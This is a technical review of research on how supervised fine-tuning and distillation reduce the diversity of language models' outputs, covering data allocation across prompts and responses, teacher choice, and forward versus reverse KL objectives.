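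## Choosing the data: more prompts or more responses per prompt

A developer limited to 12,000 training examples could collect 12,000 prompts with one response each, or 3,000 prompts with four. More prompts cover more subjects and tasks, while more responses per prompt show the model that a question can have several good answers. Studies of benchmark scores have reached different conclusions about which works better, and most did not measure how varied the trained models' outputs were. The few that measured this suggest that extra responses help only if they really differ, and that more examples from a narrow source make a model narrower.

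### Three studies that measured only scores

In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared using more prompts with using more responses per prompt, keeping the total number of responses fixed. They took a public dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses, added responses from two other models, and ranked them all with a reward model. They then tested three training sets of 48,000 ranked responses, with 24,000 prompts and two responses each, 16,000 prompts and three each, or 12,000 prompts and four each. After SFT, LLaMA-7B's average reward scores were 54.6, 55.5 and 56.1, respectively. They concluded that adding responses helps more than adding prompts.

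But their SFT runs trained the language model on only the top-ranked answer to each prompt. The extra answers improved that response by giving the reward model more to choose from. The result is therefore evidence for picking the best of four answers, not for training on all four.

The opposite conclusion comes from Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, who built seven datasets of mathematics and code problems, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all the solutions. The four smallest datasets had one solution per problem, and the largest had about 383,000 problems with nearly six solutions each on average. The researchers fitted a regression of the form

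accuracy = a log₂(prompts) + b log₂(responses per prompt) + c,

and estimated a at 4.8 and b at 2.6. They suggest that new prompts may have the greater effect, and that extra responses are a practical alternative once new prompts become hard to find. Between the two largest datasets, which had similar numbers of prompts, nearly doubling the responses per prompt raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 41% to 49%.

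The regression is weaker evidence than its close fit (R² = 0.989) suggests. It estimates three parameters from only seven datasets, and the datasets with the most responses per prompt also had many prompts. Liu and colleagues also standardised both variables, so each coefficient gives the effect of one standard deviation rather than one doubling. The number of prompts varied about tenfold across the datasets and responses per prompt about sixfold, so one standard deviation probably covers more doublings for prompts than for responses. For a developer with a fixed budget, who pays the same for either doubling, the advantage of adding prompts is probably smaller than the coefficients of 4.8 and 2.6 imply.

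In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the diversity of the training examples while keeping their number fixed. One Llama-based model wrote new responses to 117,000 prompts, and the researchers selected sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples from these. They controlled variety at three levels: the topic of a whole text, the descriptive tags that a model assigned to it, and its moderately common tokens, which exclude function words and rare tokens such as names and typos. They applied each control to either the prompts or the responses, which gave six methods. The table shows the change in an AI judge's score for Llama-2-7B, in points, from the least to the most varied set, as estimated by a fitted line.

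| What varied | 10,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Topics of prompts | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Tags of prompts | +4.9 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.5 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +10.1 |

Varied vocabulary in the responses helped most, and the effect persisted when the researchers held response length at about 500 tokens. Each prompt had only one response, so "response diversity" here means variety across the dataset. The model that wrote the responses was also the main judge, although the researchers report that other judges gave consistent results.

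None of these three experiments shows whether either choice of data preserves variety, because a model can score higher on a benchmark while giving the same answer every time.

### Several solutions to the same problem

Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, tested this choice directly by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Base on either 300 mathematics problems with one solution each or 100 problems with three. They measured outputs as well as accuracy. The solutions came from a public dataset that had sampled a teacher repeatedly to get 16 per problem. For 58% of the problems that passed their quality filter, an AI judge found that the solutions were mostly rewordings of essentially the same strategy.

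To find solutions that used different strategies, the researchers had a language model summarise each solution in three to five steps. For each step in the shorter summary, they found the closest step in the longer one by embedding distance, then averaged those distances. Two descriptions of the same method score low even if one is more detailed. When the researchers used this measure to pick the two most different solutions to a problem, a judge found that the strategies differed in 53% of pairs, compared with 27% of random pairs and 40% of pairs picked using embeddings of the full text.

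They used the measure to choose the problems, favouring those with at least one unusual solution, and to choose the three solutions to each problem. The table gives results on the hardest problems in MATH500, a standard mathematics test.

| Training set of 300 examples | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, one random solution each | 49.3% | 77.4% |
| 100 random problems, three random solutions each | 49.1% | 77.2% |
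| 100 random problems, three distinct solutions each | 50.9% | 77.4% |
| 100 selected problems, three random solutions each | 49.8% | 78.4% |
| 100 selected problems, three distinct solutions each | 52.6% | 79.3% |

Three random solutions per problem were no better than one. Choosing problems that can be solved by several methods helped more than choosing distinct solutions to random problems, presumably because many random problems had no second method. With selected problems and solutions, three solutions per problem gave the best pass@16, ahead of two (78.0%), four (79.1%) and five (78.5%).

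The gains are small. This test has 134 problems, so the 1.9-point difference between the first and last rows amounts to two or three problems. The average gain over three benchmarks was larger, at 2.8 points. Ju and colleagues also did not report a run with one solution to each of the selected problems, so part of the gain could come from better problems rather than from training on several solutions to each.

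The effect on output variety was smaller and less consistent. On problems that a model solved in 2 to 12 of 16 attempts, the average distance between its correct solutions was 15.2 after training on one solution per problem and 15.8 after training on three distinct ones. On problems that it solved at least 13 times, the distance fell from 13.3 to 12.6. Ju and colleagues interpret this pattern as useful, with the model exploring hard problems and settling on one method for easy ones. But the differences are slight, and each model has a different set of easy problems. The experiment is slightly stronger evidence that training on distinct solutions raises pass@k than that it reduces narrowing.

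The advantage remained after both models received the same reinforcement learning. The model trained on three distinct solutions per problem reached a pass@16 of 82.1% on MATH500, compared with 79.1% for the one-solution model. *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (2025) similarly reports that models with more divergent solutions had higher pass@1 and pass@10, and proposes selecting SFT data by how much the solutions diverge.

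A model trained on different ways of reasoning can also fail to keep them distinct. In *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens*, Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with four solutions each, from several teachers. They placed one of six numbered tags before each solution, intending each tag to trigger a different way of reasoning. After ordinary SFT with randomly assigned tags, the model reasoned in much the same way whichever tag it received.

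Their alternative computes the loss of every solution under every tag, then trains on the pairing with the lowest total loss that gives each solution its own tag. A tag that already fits one kind of solution slightly better then receives more of that kind, so the differences between tags grow. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 was 57.8% after training on one solution per question, 58.2% after ordinary SFT on four, and 64.1% with the matched tags.

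The tag test does not quite show that ordinary SFT collapses the different ways of reasoning, as Jia and colleagues claim. Random tags carry no information about the solution, so a well-fitted model should ignore them, but it could still produce all four kinds of solution across repeated samples. Checking this would require sampling repeatedly under a single tag. The multi-solution models also trained on four times as many examples as the single-solution ones, so the comparison does not show how best to use a fixed budget.

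### Many interchangeable answers

Open-ended prompts have far more than three good answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this case from more than 40 sources, including survey answers, poems in a given form and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence contained a task description followed by many outputs in random order. The loss covered only the outputs, and training lasted one epoch. The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. Predicting the later outputs teaches it to adjust to the earlier ones in the sequence.

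To measure coverage, Sorensen and colleagues wrote 22 tasks whose answers a program can check and drew 100 answers per task at temperature 1. Their main measure is yield, the number of distinct valid answers. They report that their models often covered more of the valid answers than the base models or the developers' instruction-tuned versions. They did not train a comparison model on one output per description, so the gain may come as much from the kind of task as from the number of outputs. Their models also fill in a task format rather than act as chat assistants.

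The strongest evidence that plain SFT can preserve variety, or restore it, comes from Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If a model gives answer a with probability q(a), then

C(q) = Σ q(a)².

The reciprocal, 1/C, is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same C. For a group of m people of whom mₐ gave answer a, the estimate of C is the share of pairs who agree, Σ mₐ(mₐ − 1) / [m(m − 1)]. Suppose ten people name a fruit, and four say "apple", three say "banana" and the other three each say something different. Then 18 of 90 ordered pairs agree, so C is 0.20. A model that says "apple" 70% of the time, "banana" 20% and "cherry" 10% has a C of 0.54. The collision ratio, R, is the model's C divided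 by the people's C, which is 2.7 here. An R of 1 means the model is as varied as the people, and a higher R means it is narrower.

Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group, asked a survey question and listed the possible answers. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the median ratio for every model on every survey stayed within 10% of 1. The test for the largest survey covered 18,270 combinations of question and group. Most of these could not have appeared in 3,000 examples, so the models must have learned how opinions vary partly from similar prompts.

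Fine-tuning on small datasets sometimes made the results worse. The ratio for the fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, rose as high as 2.2 early in fine-tuning on one survey, and recovered only with more data. The researchers also trained the models on programs that people had submitted to coding problems, and compared the programs by structure rather than by exact match. Two models started more varied than the human programmers and two started less varied, and all four moved closer to the human level.

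Part of their theory helps in deciding how many responses to collect per prompt. A model whose probabilities are right on average, but depend on which responses happened to be in its training set, will on average be narrower than the population. Suppose people's answers are evenly split among four options, so two people agree 25% of the time. If a model memorised the proportions in n responses to that prompt, two answers sampled from it would agree with an average probability of 0.25 + 0.75/n. This probability is 100% for one response, 50% for three, 44% for four and about 33% for ten, so the first few extra responses help most. This is close to a worst case, because a model also learns alternatives from similar prompts.

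Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's and the population's collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the forward KL divergence, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms). This bound is useful for survey answers, because a divergence of 0.01 would limit the gap to 0.1. It is almost no use for long answers, because an excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. The bound is then about 2.2, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

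### Why more examples can narrow a model

In the survey experiments, more data made most of the models' outputs more varied. But when Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their own base models on Tülu 3's SFT data, a mixture of about 939,000 instructions and responses, using more examples made the models' stories more similar in meaning. Across model sizes, training lengths and other settings, the models that assigned the highest probability to held-out responses from the same data also wrote the least varied stories.

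The two results agree if SFT moves the variety of a model's outputs, up or down, towards that of its training data. The survey answers were more varied than those most of the models gave before SFT, while the Tülu responses were probably less varied than the base models' stories. Diversity fell as the fit to held-out responses improved, which is what uniform references would produce, so overconfidence about the training references is unlikely to be the main cause.

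Springer and colleagues tested this explanation with short synthetic stories labelled by topic and narrator persona. They made training sets of about 200,000 stories each. Some sets spread the stories evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, and others used 8, 12 or 23 personas. After ordinary SFT, a 2.5-billion-parameter model wrote more varied stories when its training set was more varied. Dataset size was the same each time, so it cannot explain the difference.

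They describe the process by separating what an answer is about from how the model writes it. For a prompt x, a response y and a set of semantic choices z, such as a story's setting and characters, the fine-tuning data follow

P*(y | x) = Σ R*(z | x) × Q*(y | x, z), summed over z.

R* is how often each choice, such as a story's setting, appears in the training data, and Q* is how the text is written given that choice. Suppose nine in ten training stories are set in a quiet village. Developers want the model to learn Q*, which covers coherent plots, good prose and following the instructions. They usually do not want it to learn R*, the preference for villages, but training with cross-entropy teaches it both.

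The distinction is less clear for some other tasks. For dangerous requests, developers want fine-tuning to change the answer's content from instructions to a refusal. On a mathematics problem, the choice of method affects whether the answer is right.

### Larger models

Larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely, so on this account they should narrow more. Zhang and colleagues had already noticed in NoveltyBench that larger assistants from the same family tend to be less varied. Springer and colleagues confirmed this for stories from the Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion. As size increased, the base models' stories became more varied, while the assistants' became less varied. Asking for several different stories in one conversation reduced the gap but didn't close it, although for Llama it stopped variety from declining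 with size.

Those assistants had also been through preference or reward training, so they don't isolate the effect of SFT. Springer and colleagues isolated it by training three models themselves. The table gives the semantic entropy of those models' stories.

| Model | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
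| Loss from SFT | 1.38 | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Share of the loss avoided | 73% | 56% | 85% |

SFT reduced variety least in the smallest model and most in the middle one, and the three fine-tuned models ended up almost equally varied. It is well established that larger finished assistants tell less varied stories, but three model sizes are too few to show that SFT alone causes variety to decline steadily with size.

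### Annotation-anchored training

Springer and colleagues propose the remedy in the fourth row of the table, which aims to learn Q* while keeping the base model's own R. A language model labels each pretraining passage with short tags for features such as topic, setting, people and tone, and the new model is pretrained to predict the tags and then the passage. It therefore learns a wide range of things to write about and can state them as tags.

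Each SFT example consists of a prompt, tags describing the response, and the response. The loss excludes the tags, so the model learns to write a response that fits them without learning which tags the fine-tuning data favour. To answer a new prompt, the model first generates tags and then a response that follows them, and the user sees only the response. In one example, the model generated tags for Baghdad and a character called Mir Hussein. The story included Mir Hussein but opened in an unnamed place.

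At 2.5 billion parameters, this avoided about 85% of the diversity loss caused by ordinary SFT, and scores on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics tests stayed within about a point of the ordinary model's on average. However, the measured improvement depends on the judge. When GPT-5.4 labelled stories from the same two models at temperature 1, the difference in entropy was 0.71, half the 1.42 measured with the original judge.

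Even when the tags are left out of the loss, training on the responses can change which tags the model generates, because the same weights produce both. This may be one reason the method did not preserve all of the base model's variety.

The main drawback is that the method changes pretraining. Labelling the corpus took about three days on a machine with eight H100 processors, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model on the same hardware. Developers can reuse the labels for models of any size, so labelling takes less time relative to pretraining for larger models. The tags also displaced some ordinary text, because the training budget was fixed.

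Most developers start from someone else's base model and cannot add tags to its pretraining. When Springer and colleagues used tags only during SFT, entropy at 1 billion parameters was 7.06, compared with 6.64 for ordinary SFT and 7.67 for the full method. They kept the tags in the loss in that test, so the model also learned the fine-tuning data's preferences. The result with synthetic stories is more useful to these developers, because varied training data led to varied outputs without any change to the method.

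### Dividing a budget of 12,000 examples

Suppose a developer is fine-tuning a base model into a general assistant and can pay for 12,000 examples. The developer could reasonably collect one response for most prompts and several for prompts where good answers differ.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Responses to each | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with one right answer | 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
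| Mathematics and code with one usual method | 1,500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| Mathematics and code with several methods | 500 | 3 | 1,500 |
| Stories, advice and other open-ended requests | 1,000 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Short choices and contested questions | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Total | 7,100 | | 12,000 |

The exact numbers are a judgement, since no study has tested such a mixture. Problems with several methods get three solutions, following the best result of Ju and colleagues. Short choices get ten responses because these are quick to write and a model needs many answers to learn how often each one occurs. The responses to one prompt should come from different people or models where possible, though how many teachers to use is a separate decision.

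Before training, the developer should compare the responses to each open-ended prompt and replace any that only reword another. The developer should also set aside some prompts of every kind and collect about ten independent answers to each open-ended one.

To find out whether the extra responses helped, the developer needs to train a second model on 12,000 prompts with one response each, in the same proportions and for the same number of updates. Suppose two people's answers to the reserved short-choice prompts match 20% of the time and the one-response model's answers match 60% of the time, for a collision ratio of 3. If the mixed model's answers match 30% of the time, its ratio is 1.5 and the extra responses have helped. The developer can count two stories as matching if a classifier or a reader judges them essentially the same.

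Several results would show that the allocation had failed:

- Both models have a ratio near 3 on the reserved prompts. If the training responses to each prompt also matched about 60% of the time, the developer paid for repetition and needs more varied sources.
- The mixed model has a ratio near 1 on its training prompts but near 3 on the reserved ones. It has memorised sets of answers, and the same money would be better spent on more open-ended prompts with two responses each.
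- The one-response model is clearly more accurate on reserved factual and mathematics questions. The mixed model has seen too few prompts.
- The mixed model's ratio is near 1, but many of its answers are wrong or unlike any that people gave. The collision ratio does not measure quality.

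## Choosing the teacher: what students copy from aligned models

A developer who needs 12,000 responses will often have a language model write them, because people are slower and cost more. This teacher is usually an aligned model, so its answers may be narrow before the student trains on them. How much of that narrowness the student copies depends partly on whether it learns from the teacher's text or probabilities.

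### Learning from text or from probabilities

In sequence-level distillation, the teacher generates whole answers and the student trains on them with ordinary SFT. The developer needs only the text, so this works with commercial models whose probabilities are private. Token-level distillation trains the student to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's at every position of an answer. This requires the teacher's probabilities and, in its simple form, a shared vocabulary.

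With sequence-level distillation, the student can at best learn the distribution that produced the dataset, which depends on the sampling settings and any filtering as well as the teacher. Suppose a question has two good answers, and people give A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, while an aligned teacher gives A 95% of the time. A thousand samples at temperature 1 would contain about 50 Bs. At temperature 0.7, the teacher's probability for B drops to 1.5%, or about 15 samples in a thousand. Adding a top-p of 0.9 removes B completely, because A's probability alone exceeds 0.9. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) used both settings to generate the training data for *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. Filtering can also remove B if the raters or reward model slightly prefer A.

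Taking one sample per prompt makes this worse. Even at temperature 1, a single sample from this teacher has a 5% chance of being B. The chance of getting at least one B rises to 19% with four samples and 40% with ten, whereas four people would give at least one B 87% of the time. As in any SFT run with one reference per prompt, the student can then learn to put nearly all its probability on one answer to each prompt, even if the dataset as a whole keeps the teacher's 95-to-5 split.

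Token-level distillation avoids that problem because the target for every prompt includes the 5% for B. With forward KL, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is q − p, where q is the student's probability and p is the teacher's. The SFT gradient has the same form, but distillation stops raising A's probability at 95% instead of 100%. The student still gives B far less often than people do, because distillation can't restore variety that the teacher lacks.

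### Where the answers in common datasets come from

Aligned models wrote the answers in most of the datasets behind the evidence on SFT and narrowing.

| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Experiment that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF | Klypa and Cherednichenko, six models |
| UltraFeedback | A pool of models that includes GPT-4 and Llama chat models | Klypa and Cherednichenko, repeat of the experiment |
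| Olmo 3 Think | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models | Karouzos and colleagues, loss from base to Think |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | Karouzos and colleagues, partial recovery after Think |
| Reddit summaries | Reddit users | Kirk and colleagues, summarisation |
| Opinion surveys | Survey respondents | Skobelev and colleagues, collision ratios |

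The clearest evidence that SFT narrows a base model is the 62% loss in Olmo 3 Think and the doubled overlap after training on Alpaca. In both cases, the training answers came from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The experiments therefore show what happens when a base model imitates assistants, but not what SFT would do with varied answers. The 2022 results for text-davinci-002 left that question open too.

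In one of Klypa and Cherednichenko's examples, Mistral-12B trained on Alpaca often responded to requests for a funny joke with nearly the same joke. The cause is hard to identify. Cross-entropy training may have concentrated the model's probability on a few jokes, and the model may also have accurately learned that text-davinci-003, which generated Alpaca's responses, tells few jokes.

The results look different when people wrote the training answers. Kirk's summarisation model kept plenty of variety in wording, and most of the survey-trained models were about as varied as the respondents. This favours the explanation that students copy narrowness from their teachers, but summaries and multiple-choice surveys also differ from general chat, which could explain the results too. A fair test must keep the prompts and student model the same and change only who writes the answers.

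### Human answers and model answers to the same prompts

Schaffelder and Gatt ran a test of this kind with Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 prompts with answers written by people. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for three epochs on one of three versions of the data, with answers from people, from a single Llama model, or from four models of similar size from different developers. The model-written answers averaged 243 tokens and the human ones 79.

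The table compares the fine-tuned models on held-out Dolly prompts. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Variety is 100 × (1 − Self-BLEU) over a sample of 100 responses to different prompts, so a higher score means more varied responses. For each student, the model-written answers come from models of about its own size.

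| Training answers | 8B: perplexity on human text | 8B: variety | 70B: perplexity on human text | 70B: variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.33 | 55.1 | 5.94 | 58.4 |
| One Llama model | 11.04 | 53.7 | 5.86 | 55.1 |
| Four models | 6.88 | 53.0 | 4.42 | 58.9 |
| People | 4.34 | 52.1 | 3.68 | 61.5 |

Training on human answers lowered the models' perplexity on human text the most, as expected when the training and test answers come from the same source. Answers from four models also helped, while answers from one Llama model made the 8B student worse and left the 70B student almost unchanged.

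The results for variety are less clear. Training on human answers produced the most varied 70B model but the least varied 8B model. Within single responses, both students were most varied when trained on human answers and least varied when trained on the single Llama teacher. But human answers are much shorter, and short texts repeat themselves less. Schaffelder and Gatt found no significant differences in meaning, measured by embedding distance.

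The experiment has two larger limits as evidence about narrowing. Both students had already been through instruction and preference training, so the results do not show how much variety a base model would have kept if trained on human answers. The measures all compare either passages within one response or responses to different prompts. None shows whether a student varies its answers to the same prompt, which is where the losses in Olmo 3 appeared.

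Training on human answers also made the 8B model less safe. It gave seriously harmful responses to 47% of a set of dangerous requests, compared with 1% for the original model and 2% to 4% for the versions trained on model-written answers. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human text moves the model further from its starting point and so erases more of its safety training. A developer who switches to human answers should test refusals again.

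Making model-written data more varied also doesn't make it equivalent to human data. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports that more varied generated data lowered test loss in question answering and story completion. But models trained on generated data always did worse than those trained on real data, even when the generated data were more varied, likely because the generated answers varied in different ways from the real ones. The study measured loss rather than the variety of outputs, so it shows how well the students matched people but doesn't directly show how narrow they became.

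### One teacher or several

Using several teachers helps only if they disagree. Suppose N teachers contribute equally to a dataset. Let W be the average chance that two answers from the same teacher match, and B the average chance that answers from two different teachers match. The chance that two random answers to a prompt match is then

C = W/N + (1 − 1/N) × B.

Suppose there are four teachers, and two answers from the same teacher match 60% of the time (W), while answers from different teachers match 10% of the time (B). C is then 22.5%, far below the 60% for one teacher. If B is 55% instead, C is 56%, so the extra teachers barely lower it. A developer can estimate W and B before paying for a full dataset by collecting ten answers per teacher to each of a few dozen open-ended prompts.

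In Schaffelder and Gatt's comparison, students usually did better with four teachers than with one, but the students and the single teacher were always Llama models. The 8B student with one teacher was in effect training on its own earlier outputs. A single Qwen or Gemma teacher might have helped as much as the mixture did. Testing this would require training the same student on each of the four teachers separately and on the mixture.

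The Olmo 3 evidence is mixed too. Karouzos and colleagues argue that two teachers cannot represent the range of perspectives needed for contested questions and common misconceptions, and that this is why Think lost 78% and 79% of the base model's diversity on them. The second round of SFT, which added more sources, only partly fits this argument. It restored variety on misconceptions but barely on free-form tasks, which include the contested questions. Perhaps the new teachers' answers differed on misconceptions but were balanced in the same way on contested questions.

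Models from different developers resemble one another, though researchers dispute how much. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 25 models 50 times each on 100 open-ended requests from real users, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. The average embedding similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a line of phone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

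Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to one prompt share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. They found that pairs of same-prompt answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarities between models. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, the main threshold in the original analysis. The original same-prompt pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some effect remained. Neither team collected human answers to the same prompts, so it is unclear how similar different people's answers would be.

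Labelling the content of the answers gives firmer evidence than comparing their embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the answers from 43 open-weight models that Jiang's team had shared. The rest used many less common images, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer's team tried, so these figures overstate how similar the models are in general.

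None of this shows that shared teachers cause the similarity. Jiang and colleagues call the causes unclear and mention shared data pipelines and contamination by synthetic data only as possibilities. Human writers have also compared time to a river for centuries, so each model could have learned the image from pretraining text. A direct test would be to fine-tune two unrelated base models on one teacher's answers, then fine-tune fresh copies of them on answers from two different teachers. If the students were more alike with a shared teacher than with separate ones, the shared teacher would be the cause.

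There is better evidence that different sizes from one model family are poor substitutes for different teachers. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, Zucchet and Linderman (2026) used three sizes of Qwen3 to teach the same small student, and teacher size barely affected the student's entropy. The developer had distilled all three teachers from the same larger models, and the teachers also had nearly the same entropy on their own answers. Zucchet and Linderman cite *Rethinking on-policy distillation of large language models* (2026) for a stronger result, that teachers from one pipeline give nearly identical next-token probabilities on the text a student writes.

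### Forward and reverse KL when the student cannot match the teacher

A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities also has to choose how to measure the gap between the two models. Forward and reverse KL are both minimized when the student matches the teacher exactly. Zucchet and Linderman also show that they give nearly the same updates when the student is already close to the teacher and can represent its distribution. The choice therefore matters when the student is too small to match the teacher or starts far from it.

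Suppose a teacher recommends different fruits for a pie and for a smoothie, but the student is too small to distinguish the two prompts and has to use one distribution for both. The average of the teacher's two distributions minimizes forward KL, while their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one, minimizes reverse KL.

| Distribution | Apple | Cherry | Banana | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
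| Teacher, pie | 50% | 49% | 1% | 1.07 |
| Teacher, smoothie | 50% | 1% | 49% | 1.07 |
| Student, forward KL | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.50 |
| Student, reverse KL | 78% | 11% | 11% | 0.98 |

The forward-KL student's outputs are more varied than its teacher's, but a quarter of them recommend bananas for a pie. The reverse-KL student makes that mistake less often but outputs "apple" more often than the teacher does.

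The increase under forward KL follows a general rule. Zucchet and Linderman prove that for a model with a softmax output, once training has settled,

average student entropy = average teacher entropy + average forward KL from teacher to student.

In the fruit example, the remaining forward KL is 0.43 bits, which accounts for the rise from 1.07 to 1.50 bits. The proof involves scaling all the final layer's weights by the same factor. At the optimum, a small change in scale cannot lower the loss, which is true only if the student's entropy equals its cross-entropy with the teacher.

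SFT is a special case in which the teacher is whatever process produced the references, so the rule predicts that a fully trained model's entropy equals its loss on its training data. Zucchet and Linderman confirmed this for OLMo 2 models of several sizes, both after pretraining and after SFT. Entropy still fell during SFT, which they attribute to the low entropy of the fine-tuning data. This is evidence that uniform references are the main cause of narrowing in those models.

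A model that satisfies this rule can still be overconfident. If it has memorised its references, its training loss and entropy are both close to zero, which satisfies the rule. Only the loss on held-out references would reveal the problem. After SFT, the rule no longer held on the pretraining data, so a model can be well matched to its latest data but not to what it learned before.

Reverse KL has no equivalent guarantee. It usually lowers entropy, but in Zucchet and Linderman's simulations it raised entropy when the teacher was very uncertain or there were too many contexts for the student to learn. They did not see average entropy increase in their language models.

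#### Why reverse KL makes students overconfident

The gradient of reverse KL with respect to token j's logit is q × [ln(q/p) − KL(Q‖P)], where q and p are the student's and teacher's probabilities for that token. Because the gradient is multiplied by q, the update is close to zero for any answer the student has almost stopped giving. If the teacher gives answer B a probability of 5% and the student gives it 0.1%, the update that raises B's logit is about twelve times weaker under reverse KL than under forward KL. Reverse KL is therefore a poor way to bring back answers that earlier SFT has removed.

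Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, identify another problem. If q is now the student's probability for the target token, reverse KL splits into two parts:

reverse KL = T + (1 − q) × N.

T measures how differently the two models divide probability between the target token and all other tokens, and N measures how differently they divide the remainder among those other tokens. The student can reduce the second part either by improving N or by raising q, its probability for the target token, which shrinks the weight on N. Even when q equals the teacher's probability, any mismatch among the other tokens keeps pushing q up. A small student will nearly always have such a mismatch, so it tends to become more confident than its teacher.

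Their diversity-aware version replaces the weight (1 − q) with a constant, set to 0.5 in the main experiments, so raising q no longer hides a mismatch among the other tokens. They tested it on teacher and student pairs from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OPT families, fine-tuning each teacher on Dolly before distilling it.

The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.755 with forward KL, 0.600 with reverse KL and 0.622 with the new version, which recovered only about a seventh of the gap. Average confidence was 0.75 with forward KL and 0.91 with reverse KL, which was higher than the teacher's. Self-BLEU, though, was nearly the same for forward and reverse KL. Luong and colleagues blame the objective for the student's lack of variety, because the teacher's outputs were varied and close to the reference answers.

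Some of the extra variety from forward KL was not useful. For the Qwen3 pair, an AI judge gave the student's answers an average score of 22 out of 100 with forward KL, 30 with reverse KL and 42 with the diversity-aware version. Luong and colleagues' method is worth trying because it improved quality while slightly increasing variety, but it doesn't restore variety to the forward-KL level.

Keeping probabilities for only the k most likely tokens can also change the student's entropy. Developers often do this because storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space. They then either rescale the k probabilities to sum to one or put the remaining probability into one extra category. In Zucchet and Linderman's simulations, the effect depended on which of these methods they used and on whether the k tokens were the student's or the teacher's most likely. Two training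 runs described as using "forward KL" may therefore affect variety differently.

### When the teacher grades the student's own answers

A student trained on a teacher's text never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers. The teacher then computes the probability that it would have given to each token in the same context. In the cheapest version, each sampled token y earns the reward

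A = ln p(y) − ln q(y),

which is positive when the teacher rates the token as more likely than the student does. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and those with negative rewards less likely. On average, this reduces the reverse KL.

The teacher can correct only what the student writes. Suppose the student answers A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, while the teacher answers A 95% of the time and B 5%. A sample of B earns a large reward of 1.6, but B appears only once in a hundred samples. If the student has stopped producing B entirely, training can't bring it back because there are no samples of B to reward.

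Students trained this way often have low entropy, and either the reverse KL or the use of the student's own text could be responsible. Zucchet and Linderman separated the two by distilling Qwen3 assistants into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems, using each direction of KL with text from each model. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but this effect was two to three times smaller than the effect of KL direction. They ran each combination only once, but the ordering was the same throughout. A developer can therefore raise entropy by switching to forward KL while keeping the benefits of on-policy training.

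Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured how much of a teacher's uncertainty its student keeps. On competition mathematics, a Qwen3-8B teacher had high entropy at 18.5% of the tokens it wrote, while its 1.7-billion-parameter student had high entropy at only 6.8%. High-entropy tokens often occur where a solution could go in several directions.

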